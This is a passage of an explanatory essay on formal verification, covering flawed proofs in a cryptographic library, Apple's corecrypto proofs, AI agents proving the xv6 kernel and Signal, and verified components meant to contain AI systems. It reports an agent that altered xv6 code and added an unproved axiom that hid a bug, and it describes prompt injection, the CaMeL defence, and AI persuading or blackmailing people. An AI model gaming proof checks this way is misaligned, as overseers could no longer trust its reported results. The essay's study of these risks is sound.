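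The mistake in the ML-KEM specification is also one wrong constant. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing. ML-KEM's compression step divides by 3,329, so the specification correctly adds 1,664. Decompression divides by a power of two, but the specification still adds 1,664. When the divisor is 2, decompressing 0 should give 0, but the formula gives 1,664 / 2 = 832.

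The Rust code handled both ML-KEM steps correctly, so the specification errors did not harm users. The proofs should have failed, because correct code cannot match a wrong specification. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains that the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. The build system also skipped the false lemma by default, although Cryspen's documentation listed that file as fully verified. HACL*'s developers had run their own specifications on published test data, and doing the same here would probably have exposed both errors.

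Symbolic Software claims that the faulty multiplication model makes the proofs that depend on it worthless. That may be too strong, because the solver had no access to the faulty definition and instead used separate statements that describe ordinary multiplication. The solver would go wrong only if a proof also used the definition. Still, Cryspen had not proved those statements, and they contradict the definition they are supposed to describe.

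Bhargavan replied on 12 February 2026 that no one had found a bug in the verified code. He admitted that he had introduced the SHA-3 fault, in code that his own machines never ran, and said the Ed25519 fault was in an unverified wrapper. He stressed that libcrux was still in pre-release. His post did not mention hpke-rs, and it predates Symbolic Software's publication of the four faults in specifications and proofs.

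None of the thirteen faults made proved code return a wrong result, so Bhargavan's claim still holds for the code that users run. But the four later faults show that Cryspen's list of verified files was unreliable.

Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then merged them under its chief executive's name. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with reporting the Ed25519 and crash faults. In March Cryspen fixed both ML-DSA verification faults and credited him again. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post critical of the company, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". In its *libcrux 0.0.4* documentation, Cryspen now promises an advisory for every release that fixes a bug.

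Symbolic Software has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells security reviews and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. But anyone can check the arithmetic behind its main findings. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though he judged that Amazon documented the limits of its proofs more clearly and ran the proofs more systematically.

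### Apple keeps C and assembly

In May 2026, Apple published proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA in corecrypto, the cryptographic library on its more than 2.5 billion active devices. Apple's engineers write the algorithms in portable C and replace the most critical routines with hand-tuned Arm assembly. They considered existing verification tools, but most of them did not support Arm assembly, covered only one language at a time or required new developer tools. They therefore kept their code and built the proof around it:

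- Engineers translate the C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing algorithms. A tool called SAW then checks that the C code matches this description.
- Another tool translates the Cryptol description into Isabelle, where engineers prove that it matches the standard.
- For each assembly routine, engineers prove that it gives the same results as the C routine it replaces. They do not have to relate the assembly to the standard directly.

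An error in the first translation would make SAW's check fail, so nobody has to trust it. Engineers also translate the standard into Isabelle by hand, and a mistake there could go unnoticed, as in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM.

The proof took more than 50,000 steps, but Apple does not say how many people worked on it or for how long. The proof exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could have produced wrong results in rare cases without failing any existing test. Apple also found and repaired an error in someone else's proof.

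Apple assumes that the C compiler works correctly. SAW could not verify ML-DSA for every message length, so Apple uses ordinary testing for the rest. Apple also relies on testing to detect timing leaks, whereas HACL*'s proofs rule out secret-dependent branches and memory accesses in its source code.

Apple's experience shows that verified cryptography does not require a new language. But Apple's C code already avoids much of what makes C hard to verify. Its example is a loop that runs a fixed number of times, adding two arrays of numbers and writing the result to a third.

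## Proofs written by AI for code not designed to be verified

The designers of seL4, SPARK and Hyperkernel chose their restrictions when people had to write the invariants and, in seL4's case, most of the proof. AI models can now do much of this work. Donaldson considers the models of late 2025 a step change. With their help he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. A proof assistant checks whatever the model writes, so nobody has to trust the model. If labour was the main reason for the restrictions, people should now be able to verify programs written without them.

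### A kernel that breaks seL4's rules

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) tried this in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* on xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel that Kaashoek helped write. At 6,657 lines of C and assembly, xv6 is smaller than seL4, but it does much that seL4's designers ruled out.

| | seL4, verified configurations | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | One | Several (eight in the proof) |
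| Interrupts while the kernel runs | Disabled, with polling at a few points | Enabled |
| Kernel stacks | One | One for each process |
| Locks | None needed | Many, each protecting different data |
| Memory for kernel data | Supplied by user programs | Allocated by the kernel as it runs |
| File system and disk driver | Outside the kernel | Inside the kernel |

The proof took 102 days. AI agents, which edit files and run tools on their own, wrote nearly all of it in Rocq. The researchers ran the agents through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

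The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, running on the RISC-V model that the architecture's standards body has adopted. Nobody has to trust the compiler, but the proof has to account for whatever the compiler did. For example, xv6 keeps its processes in a table of 360-byte records, and finds a record's position by dividing its distance in bytes from the start of the table by 360. GCC avoids the slow division by shifting the distance right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and multiplying the result by a constant M. It chose M so that 45 × M equals 1 once the processor drops all but the lowest 64 bits. For the record at position 2, the distance is 720, the shift gives 90 = 2 × 45, and multiplying by M gives 2. The proof shows that this method gives the right position for every record.

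### Ownership in the proof instead of the language

With the kernel running on eight cores and interrupts arriving at any instruction, a proof cannot list the possible orders of events. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a framework called MachCSL, which uses concurrent separation logic. In this logic, a proof may mention a piece of memory only if it owns it, and two proofs cannot own the same writable memory at once. Take a counter that several cores increase:

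```
acquire(lock)
count = count + 1
release(lock)
```

- While the lock is free, the lock's invariant owns `count`.
- A core takes the lock with one indivisible instruction that writes 1 to the lock and returns the old value. If the old value was 0, ownership of `count` passes to that core. If it was 1, another core has the lock and this one tries again.
- The core that owns `count` can read it, add one and write it back as if it were the only core in the machine.
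- To release the lock, the core must hand ownership back.

The proof therefore covers a single sequence of steps, however many cores there are. Similarly, where interrupts are enabled, the proof must show that the processor could safely jump to the interrupt handler before the next instruction. The handler has its own proof about the data it owns.

SPARK enforces ownership in the language, so a programmer cannot write an ordinary doubly linked list. MachCSL enforces it in the proof, so the C code does not have to change, but someone has to work out what owns each piece of data at every point.

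### What the theorem promises

The theorem guarantees that if a user types `echo hello world` at the console, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the program when memory runs out. It also covers files, pipes and power failures. For example, if a user saves the word "again" in a file and restarts the machine, a search of that file for the letter "a" has to show the word. The theorem required proofs about the shell and several other user programs as well as the kernel. If the user overwrites the shell's own file, the theorem no longer constrains the output, but the kernel's invariants still hold.

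The theorem does not cover liveness, the property that something eventually happens. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds. The theorem also does not cover noninterference, so secret data might leak from one process to another.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the machine, much of which the researchers wrote. To check it, they ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model assumed that a disk carries out requests in order, and the emulator reordered them, so the researchers changed the model, the disk driver's invariant and the proofs. The final model still allows fewer reorderings of memory accesses than the RISC-V standard does, so the theorem does not apply to every processor that meets the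 standard.

### Bugs, and changes to xv6

The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in xv6's `grep` program. It also led to the discovery of an error in the official RISC-V model.

The researchers found one kernel bug while proving that xv6 logs every block it changes. When a program writes to a file, xv6 copies the data into a cached disk block and then records the block in a log. If the data ran from a valid page of memory into one that did not exist, xv6 copied the first part, hit an error and returned without logging the block. Programs then read the new data until the cache reused that space, and the old data afterwards.

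Another bug appeared only when two finished proofs were combined. Kernel messages and user output went to the same serial port under different rules. Each proof was correct by itself, but both assumed ownership of the port's buffer, and on the real kernel the two paths could make it overflow.

A third bug would have been hard to find by testing in the emulator that xv6's developers used. After xv6 loaded a new program, a RISC-V core could still hold old instructions from the same memory, and xv6 did not clear them. The emulator never showed this behaviour, but the RISC-V board did.

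Apart from fixing bugs, the researchers changed little. They removed some redundant checks and made the kernel handle process numbers that run past 32 bits. Two changes made xv6 less convenient. The function that prints kernel messages now takes a lock, whereas the original avoided locks so that it would still work after a student's mistake had deadlocked the kernel. The researchers also removed a keyboard shortcut for listing processes, which had skipped locks for the same reason.

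### What the people supplied

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in all. Half the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and many asked an agent to finish the proof of one function. The long ones told agents which abstraction to use, or rejected one that an agent had proposed.

Agents wrote poor specifications on their own. At first they specified the file system in terms of disk blocks, so the proof of every system call had to show that, if the power failed and the recovery code replayed the log, the resulting bytes would still form a valid file system. The agents could finish the proofs after the researchers made them define files, directories and a directory tree, and hide the log beneath them. Agents were also bad at deciding which function should own which shared data. Once a person had settled this and the function had a clear specification, agents were good at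 proving the function correct.

On several large tasks, the agents at first added lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers discarded the work and restarted with a more precise goal. Three of the hardest parts needed three attempts each. One agent changed the xv6 code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed.

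Rocq could not have caught the most worrying failure, because the theorem was true and its proof was correct. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the work was complete. It answered that the theorem about crash safety was empty, because the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

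Such mistakes matter less in the specifications of individual functions, because the final theorem does not mention those specifications, and the final proof fails if two of them conflict. People do have to understand the final theorem. Its definitions take up 4,627 lines, about as many as seL4's abstract specification, not counting the generated model of the processor. Of these lines, 1,591 describe what the console may show, and nearly all the rest describe the machine.

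### Cost, size and upkeep

Two people working for 102 days put in at most seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4's original proof. The difference is large even considering that the seL4 team had to develop many of its own methods, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on an existing logic and processor model and had years of experience verifying file systems.

They paid under $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of several computers. Because the subscriptions have a flat price, that figure does not reflect how much computing the agents used. The agents read 174 billion tokens (fragments of text), 172 billion of them from a cache. At an assumed 50 cents per million, the cached tokens alone would cost about $86,000.

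The development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,000 of them, and agents wrote the other 1.27 million. About 725,000 lines concern the xv6 kernel itself, or 109 for each line of its code, compared with 23 in seL4's 2009 proof. The xv6 proof describes the hardware in far more detail than seL4's, and its agents often spelled out steps that a person would leave to general-purpose automation, because the longer proofs are quicker to check. Checking everything takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. An agent later ported the development to Lean, which halved its length and made checking five times as fast. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports a similar port of the CompCert compiler, which took parallel agents six weeks.

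Any change to xv6's source moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel and breaks proofs that mention them. The researchers updated the proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times. The typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the code had changed a specification. seL4's team needed about a person-year to re-verify reply capabilities, but most of the xv6 updates were mechanical, so this comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The slowest work in the xv6 project was strengthening specifications that many other proofs already used, which is also why reply capabilities took so long.

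### The Signal protocol

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified code for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the researchers worked on an Arm binary of libsignal, the library that the Signal app uses. The work, which DeepMind calls AlphaProof Code, went through these stages:

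- Agents wrote Lean definitions of Arm instructions, memory, system calls and Linux processes.
- Researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. One goal is that messages stay protected before and after an attacker briefly controls a device.
- Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million lines showing that the binary's instructions carry it out.
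- Agents reviewed the result and marked 1 per cent of the codebase for people to check. If that means 1 per cent of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines.

The project took four weeks. As a test, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system proved both faulty versions insecure, which is more informative than failing to prove them secure. The specifications are therefore strong enough to exclude those two faults, but two known bugs are a small sample.

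The proof covers chosen guarantees of the protocol, not the whole app, and the work uncovered no new vulnerabilities. DeepMind also had a head start. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) notes that the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code in a public project called Signal Shot, and that Google would not disclose what its own work cost. Without that figure or a count of staff, the four weeks are a poor measure of the total effort.

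According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, and compared this to sitting an exam you set yourself. The empty theorem about xv6's crash safety is an example of what he wants to avoid.

### AI provers on seL4's own theorems

Other researchers have tested models on theorems that seL4's team had already proved by hand. Models scored low on two early benchmarks, Selene and FVEL. In later work, small models trained on seL4's proofs did much better.

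| Work | Model | Theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | GPT-4 | 340 selected | 27.06% |
| FVEL | Trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | 1,077 | 88 at best, or 8% |
| AutoReal | Trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 660 | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues | Trained small models with Isabelle's own tools | FVEL benchmark | up to 77.6% |

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoReal, whose model was trained on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of its purpose. The model writes a whole proof in one go, without using Isabelle along the way. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that proposes one step at a time. Isabelle runs each step, and other tools repair failed steps and discard any that lead to a false statement. With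 this help, experts spent 71.1 per cent less effort on writing proofs.

The scores come from different sets of theorems, so only the trend is reliable. They also measure a narrower task than the xv6 project. One example from He and colleagues is a theorem that swapping the contents of two capability slots leaves no dangling pointers in the kernel. The human proof has three short steps, because someone had already proved a lemma about writing to a single slot. Much of the work was finding that lemma and stating the right invariant, and the benchmark supplies both. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed on this theorem because they misused seL4's special proof commands. However, each had only about a minute of reasoning time, whereas agents ran for thousands of hours on xv6.

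### Whether restrictions are still needed

xv6 shows that agents can verify a kernel with the kind of concurrency that seL4 and Hyperkernel avoided, at a fraction of the human effort. The gain is not limited to kernels. In slides on its work, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a proof about the ownership checker of the Move programming language. It took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without.

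But xv6 is small, and its code is simple enough for students to learn from. Matichuk's rule predicts that a kernel ten times as large would need about a hundred times as much proof. That would be over 70 million lines, which would take days to check on the same machine. MachCSL may do better than the rule predicts because it lets agents prove each function separately, but nobody has yet tested this on a much larger kernel.

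Restrictions also seem to help AI, though the evidence is indirect, because none of these projects had the same agents verify restricted and unrestricted versions of one program. The xv6 agents needed most help with concurrency and shared data structures, which seL4's designers had worked to limit. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports how agents did on more restricted code. Aeneas translates Rust into mathematical functions in Lean, relying on Rust's ownership rules to leave memory addresses out of the proof. Agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, at an estimated few dollars per line of Rust. Only 14 proofs were longer than 500 lines.

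The Signal proof, by contrast, needed 5.3 million lines just to connect the binary to the protocol. The totals are not directly comparable because the two projects verified different programs. The Aeneas proofs are also shorter partly because they prove less, leaving the Rust compiler in the trusted computing base.

Proofs that take little effort to produce can replace some coding restrictions. Holzmann banned recursion so that a tool could calculate how much stack a program needs. The xv6 theorem implies, without any such ban, that the verified user programs never overflow their stacks.

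Other restrictions are necessary because the desired property would be false without them. xv6 takes memory for the kernel and all processes from one pool, so a process can learn something about how much memory the others are using by asking for more until a request fails. No agent could prove strict noninterference for this design unless someone first changed how xv6 allocates memory. seL4 avoids the problem by making each program supply the memory for its own kernel objects.

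## AI systems built around a small verified core

seL4's proofs hold whatever program runs on the kernel, even a malicious one, and nobody has to understand the program. This suggests a way to limit AI systems based on large neural networks, whose correct behaviour nobody knows how to specify in full. Developers would leave the network unproved and prove only the small components that restrict it. One might be a kernel that isolates the network's software, a permission checker that decides which tools it may use, or a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Engineers have already used this design to contain ordinary unverified software on aircraft.

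### An untrusted Linux system on a drone

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to protect vehicles from remote attack. Its aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe in *The HACMS program* how a red team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles before the work began and after each phase. The red team had the source code and all the documentation, but no physical access. In six weeks it learned to take over the original quadcopter in flight: it made the quadcopter ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter itself.

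Researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a restricted language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the new software drops every message that is malformed or not authenticated. After this first phase, the red team spent six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed. The new version still lacked some of the original's functions and supported only about 80 per cent of its satellite-guided navigation.

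Real aircraft carry software that nobody will rewrite, so in the second phase the researchers added an ordinary Linux system with camera software. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the design. seL4 ran Linux in a virtual machine on the mission computer, while a separate flight computer kept the aircraft in the air. A small cryptographic component held the keys and had the only connection to the driver for the flight computer. Linux could send messages to this component but could not access its memory. The capability layout, generated from a description of the components, gave Linux no other route to the flight computer.

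The red team then received administrator rights inside Linux, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. In six weeks the team could not escape the virtual machine or disrupt the flight. During one test flight it destroyed the camera software, and the quadcopter kept flying. In February 2017 the team attacked Little Bird in flight, using rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick, and again could not affect safe operation. According to DARPA, two test pilots were on board. Heiser adds that DARPA invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and that none succeeded.

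These are strong results, because the attackers knew the whole design and started from inside the system. But they are test results, and no theorem covered the whole aircraft. Klein and colleagues had proofs about the kernel, the capability layout and some of the communication code, and argued informally from these that the system was secure. They trusted the cryptographic component without proving it correct, and excluded radio jamming. A compromised camera could also still send false data to the mission-management software, which had to check whatever it received.

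The aircraft also did not need its camera software to fly. An AI system is harder to contain because the untrusted part does the useful work. Collins Aerospace (2025) came closer to this case by running unmodified software for a multi-drone surveillance mission in a virtual machine on seL4, in a simulation with real hardware. seL4 controls what goes in and out of the virtual machine, but something else has to recognise when the software chooses a dangerous route.

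### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller with no guarantees normally runs the machine while a decision module monitors it. The module hands over to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could no longer keep it safe. Crenshaw (2008) traces the architecture to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use the term "recoverable region" for the set of states from which the simple controller can guarantee recovery.

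Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot towards a wall at 6 m/s. The motor can accelerate the robot by at most 2 m/s². The simple controller only brakes, at 4 m/s², which stops the robot within 6²/(2 × 4) = 4.5 metres. The decision module checks the robot ten times a second.

Switching at 4.5 metres would be too late. At 5.0 metres the module would leave the network in charge for another tenth of a second, during which the network might accelerate. The robot would then be 4.39 metres from the wall at 6.2 m/s, would need 4.81 metres to stop, and would hit the wall at about 1.8 m/s. The module must therefore allow for the worst action the network could take before the next check:

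```
distance needed = v·T + a·T²/2 + (v + a·T)²/(2·b)
                = 0.6 + 0.01 + 6.2²/8
                = 5.42 metres
```

Here v is the speed, T the time between checks, a the greatest acceleration and b the braking deceleration. The network keeps control at 5.5 metres, but at 5.4 metres the simple controller brakes and the robot stops 0.9 metres from the wall.

The proof uses the invariant that the robot always has enough room to brake. If the check succeeds, the invariant still holds a tenth of a second later, whatever the network does. If the check fails, braking preserves the invariant. The proof does not depend on the network's weights or training, so it still applies after someone retrains the network or replaces it with a larger one.

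The robot loses some usefulness because the module may take over even when the network was about to brake by itself. A related method, shielding, checks each proposed action and blocks or changes only the unsafe ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller doesn't need to do everything the advanced one does, as long as it can keep the system safe or make it safe again.

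This works well for the robot because a stationary robot is safe. A helicopter cannot simply stop, so its fallback must be able to fly it. An AI system that advises doctors has no obvious fallback except giving no advice, which may harm a patient who needs treatment. Researchers are nevertheless extending the scheme beyond single machines. In *GURU* (2026), learned agents do engineering and operations work, established solvers act as the fallback, and a rules engine chooses between them.

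### Proofs as a condition for acting

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful hardware should refuse to run any program that does not come with a proof that it meets a specification. A DNA synthesiser would not make a molecule, and a drone would not take off, without a proof that the action complied with its rules. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but people would keep control of the specifications and the proof checker. The checker can be very small; one for the Metamath proof language has about 300 lines of Python.

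They also expect that the most powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would convert what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but could not write down precisely how they recognise their own mother.

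Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI. They argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently capable AI may find out how. They are right that a proof exists for any safety property that holds, but it may be too long for anyone to find, so a system could be safe although nobody can prove it. The argument supports seeking proofs wherever they are feasible, but it does not show that other methods must fail.

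Their forecast that AI would soon write proofs about large programs has held up well, as the xv6 work shows. Other parts of their plan remain open problems, including sensors that provably report correctly and devices that detect every physically possible form of tampering. If a device erases its keys when it detects tampering, an attacker can also easily disable it by tampering with it.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods with three parts:

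- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification in that model.

In the robot example, the equations of motion are the world model, "never hit the wall" is the specification, and the argument about braking is the proof. Developers can use these methods without understanding the AI itself. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a design close to Simplex, with a full set of rules for the conditions the designers modelled, a smaller set that a backup system maintains in other conditions, and monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold.

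Both papers are proposals. They contain no finished proof about a general AI system and no measurement of how much usefulness it would lose.

### Restricting what an agent can do with its tools

AI agents that read email and use other programs face a more immediate problem called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, which surrounds the models with ordinary software.

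Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the budget and mentions that his address is in the meeting notes. One model sees only this request and writes a short program:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = extract(notes, "Bob's email address")
budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An interpreter for a restricted form of Python runs the program. For the second line it calls another model, which can read the notes but cannot use any tools. Instructions hidden in the notes therefore cannot add a step to the program.

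An attacker could still change the address the email goes to. CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although, unlike seL4's capabilities, they do not refer to kernel objects. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy allows only recipients who may already read the budget, the interpreter stops an email to an attacker's address or asks the user to approve it.

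CaMeL's security follows from its design and holds however either model behaves, provided the interpreter, the tools and the policies are correct. The 2025 paper gives no machine-checked proof of the interpreter's code. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planned attacks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with this protection, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without protection.

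The seven-point loss is modest, but AgentDojo's tasks are short and its policies were written for them. The design also makes some ordinary requests difficult. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the latest email from the boss requires, the model that writes the program has no access to the email, so it cannot plan the steps. Users who have to approve many actions may stop reading the approval prompts.

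Engineers at Amazon Web Services used Lean to model Cedar, the company's language for access rules, and proved properties of the model's permission checker. For example, a request fails unless some rule permits it, and a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it. The engineers test Cedar's production code, written in Rust, against the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs, but they have not proved that the two agree. In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that checks AI agents' tool calls against Cedar rules, outside the agents' own code. The proofs hold for any rules a customer writes, and the customer's rules determine how many useful actions are blocked.

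Some checks cannot be reduced to fixed rules. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate enforces the procedure each change must follow, but the judgement of whether a change is sensible remains probabilistic and depends on how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy.

### "Harmful" has no formal definition

A verified filter needs a precise rule, and nobody has one for harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague because people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm may also depend on many facts about the person who follows it.

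Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a substitute that works in normal use may fail when a capable system optimises against it. For example, a filter for medical advice might block any answer that names a dose above the legal maximum. A model trained to satisfy worried patients could still pass the filter by recommending two drugs that are dangerous together, each at a legal dose.

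Dalrymple and colleagues reply that some properties of a whole system are easier to specify than those of its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian in every image. They also list narrow targets, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. They point out that other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do.

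The narrow targets seem achievable, and seL4's access policies already work this way, but meeting them would be far from a guarantee against harm. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list would still make a new pathogen missing from it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to learn from observation.

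### Permitted actions can still do harm

A rule limits which actions an AI can take, but the AI can still choose a harmful action that the rule allows. HACMS had the same weakness. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the HACMS quadcopter rejected malformed messages but would still have been vulnerable if the protocol allowed a well-formed message that harmed the aircraft.

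In the CaMeL example, an attacker could replace Bob's address with that of Carol, who may also read the budget. The policy would still allow the email, but Bob would never receive it. Similarly, if a rule lets an agent refund up to $100 to any customer, an agent that approves 500 false claims for $100 each pays out $50,000 without breaking the rule. A limit on the daily total would reduce the loss, but would also block genuine refunds on a busy day.

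| Verified component | What a proof can guarantee | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation kernel | Code in one partition cannot change another's memory without authority | Whether the messages it may send are true |
| Permission checker | The agent uses only the tools and arguments the rules allow | Whether it chooses the right one |
| Simplex controller | The robot stops in time, if the physical model is right | Whether it should have gone there |

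A verified core can guarantee isolation and permissions, but it cannot make an AI use its permissions with good judgement. Supporters can argue that these limits are still valuable because they do not depend on the AI's intentions or intelligence, and because they cap the damage from a mistake. That is a good reason to give an agent few permissions, but people want agents for open-ended work, which usually needs broader permissions that leave more room for harm.

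Conversation is the hardest permission to limit, because an AI that can only send text to one person may still persuade that person to act on its behalf. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people. They therefore propose that secure hardware, rather than a few people, check the rules for dangerous actions such as launching nuclear weapons. This protects dangerous devices but does not help when the harmful action is an ordinary one, such as transferring money.

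### Physical models are uncertain

The warehouse robot's proof assumes that its brakes always work equally well. On a wet floor, they might slow the robot at only 2 m/s². If the simple controller took over at 5.4 metres, the robot would hit the wall at about 3.8 m/s, although the proof would contain no mistake. Designing for the wet floor would move the switching point from 5.42 to 10.22 metres, so the simple controller would take over from the network much earlier, even on dry days.

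Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million for the robot, which makes ten checks a second. The guaranteed probability is then about 96 per cent for an hour of driving and 42 per cent for a full day. The true probability may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a crash. Somebody also has to justify the figure of one in a million.

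They also reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit so that people can check them. That is an advantage. They argue less convincingly that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must live in a world predictable enough for accurate models to exist. The AI may predict the world well using a network that nobody can inspect, but a verifier needs a model that people can trust.

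People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe for all of them. If the set includes stepping into a robot's path at any moment, the robot can hardly move near people. If the set is smaller, someone may do something it leaves out.

### Faults where proved and unproved parts meet

In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three distributed systems whose developers had proved them correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or caused wrong results. The team found no errors in the proved protocols, although such errors are common in unverified systems.

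Fisher and colleagues report a similar pattern in compilers. In 2011 John Regehr's team found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. The few bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. The team found none in the proved part after six years of processor time.

These results also help testers decide where to look. Fonseca's team built a tool to test the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Klein and colleagues make the same point about HACMS, where proofs let engineers concentrate their reviews and tests on the critical code that had not been proved. A small core makes this easier because it has fewer connections to examine. But those connections matter more when the untrusted part is a capable AI, which may search them for weaknesses.

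Anjana Rajan, who runs the software company Atalanta, argued in a keynote abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit that every component of a system may behave exactly as proved while the whole remains unpredictable. In *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, Enyedi (2026) considers full verification too expensive for most modules in modern software and proposes that AI tools build programs from modules that people have reviewed, with proofs only where they are worth the effort.

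The security boundary also depends on the configuration. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let AI agents reach real systems outside their tests. A verified kernel or permission checker would have enforced those configurations as written, including any access they granted by mistake.
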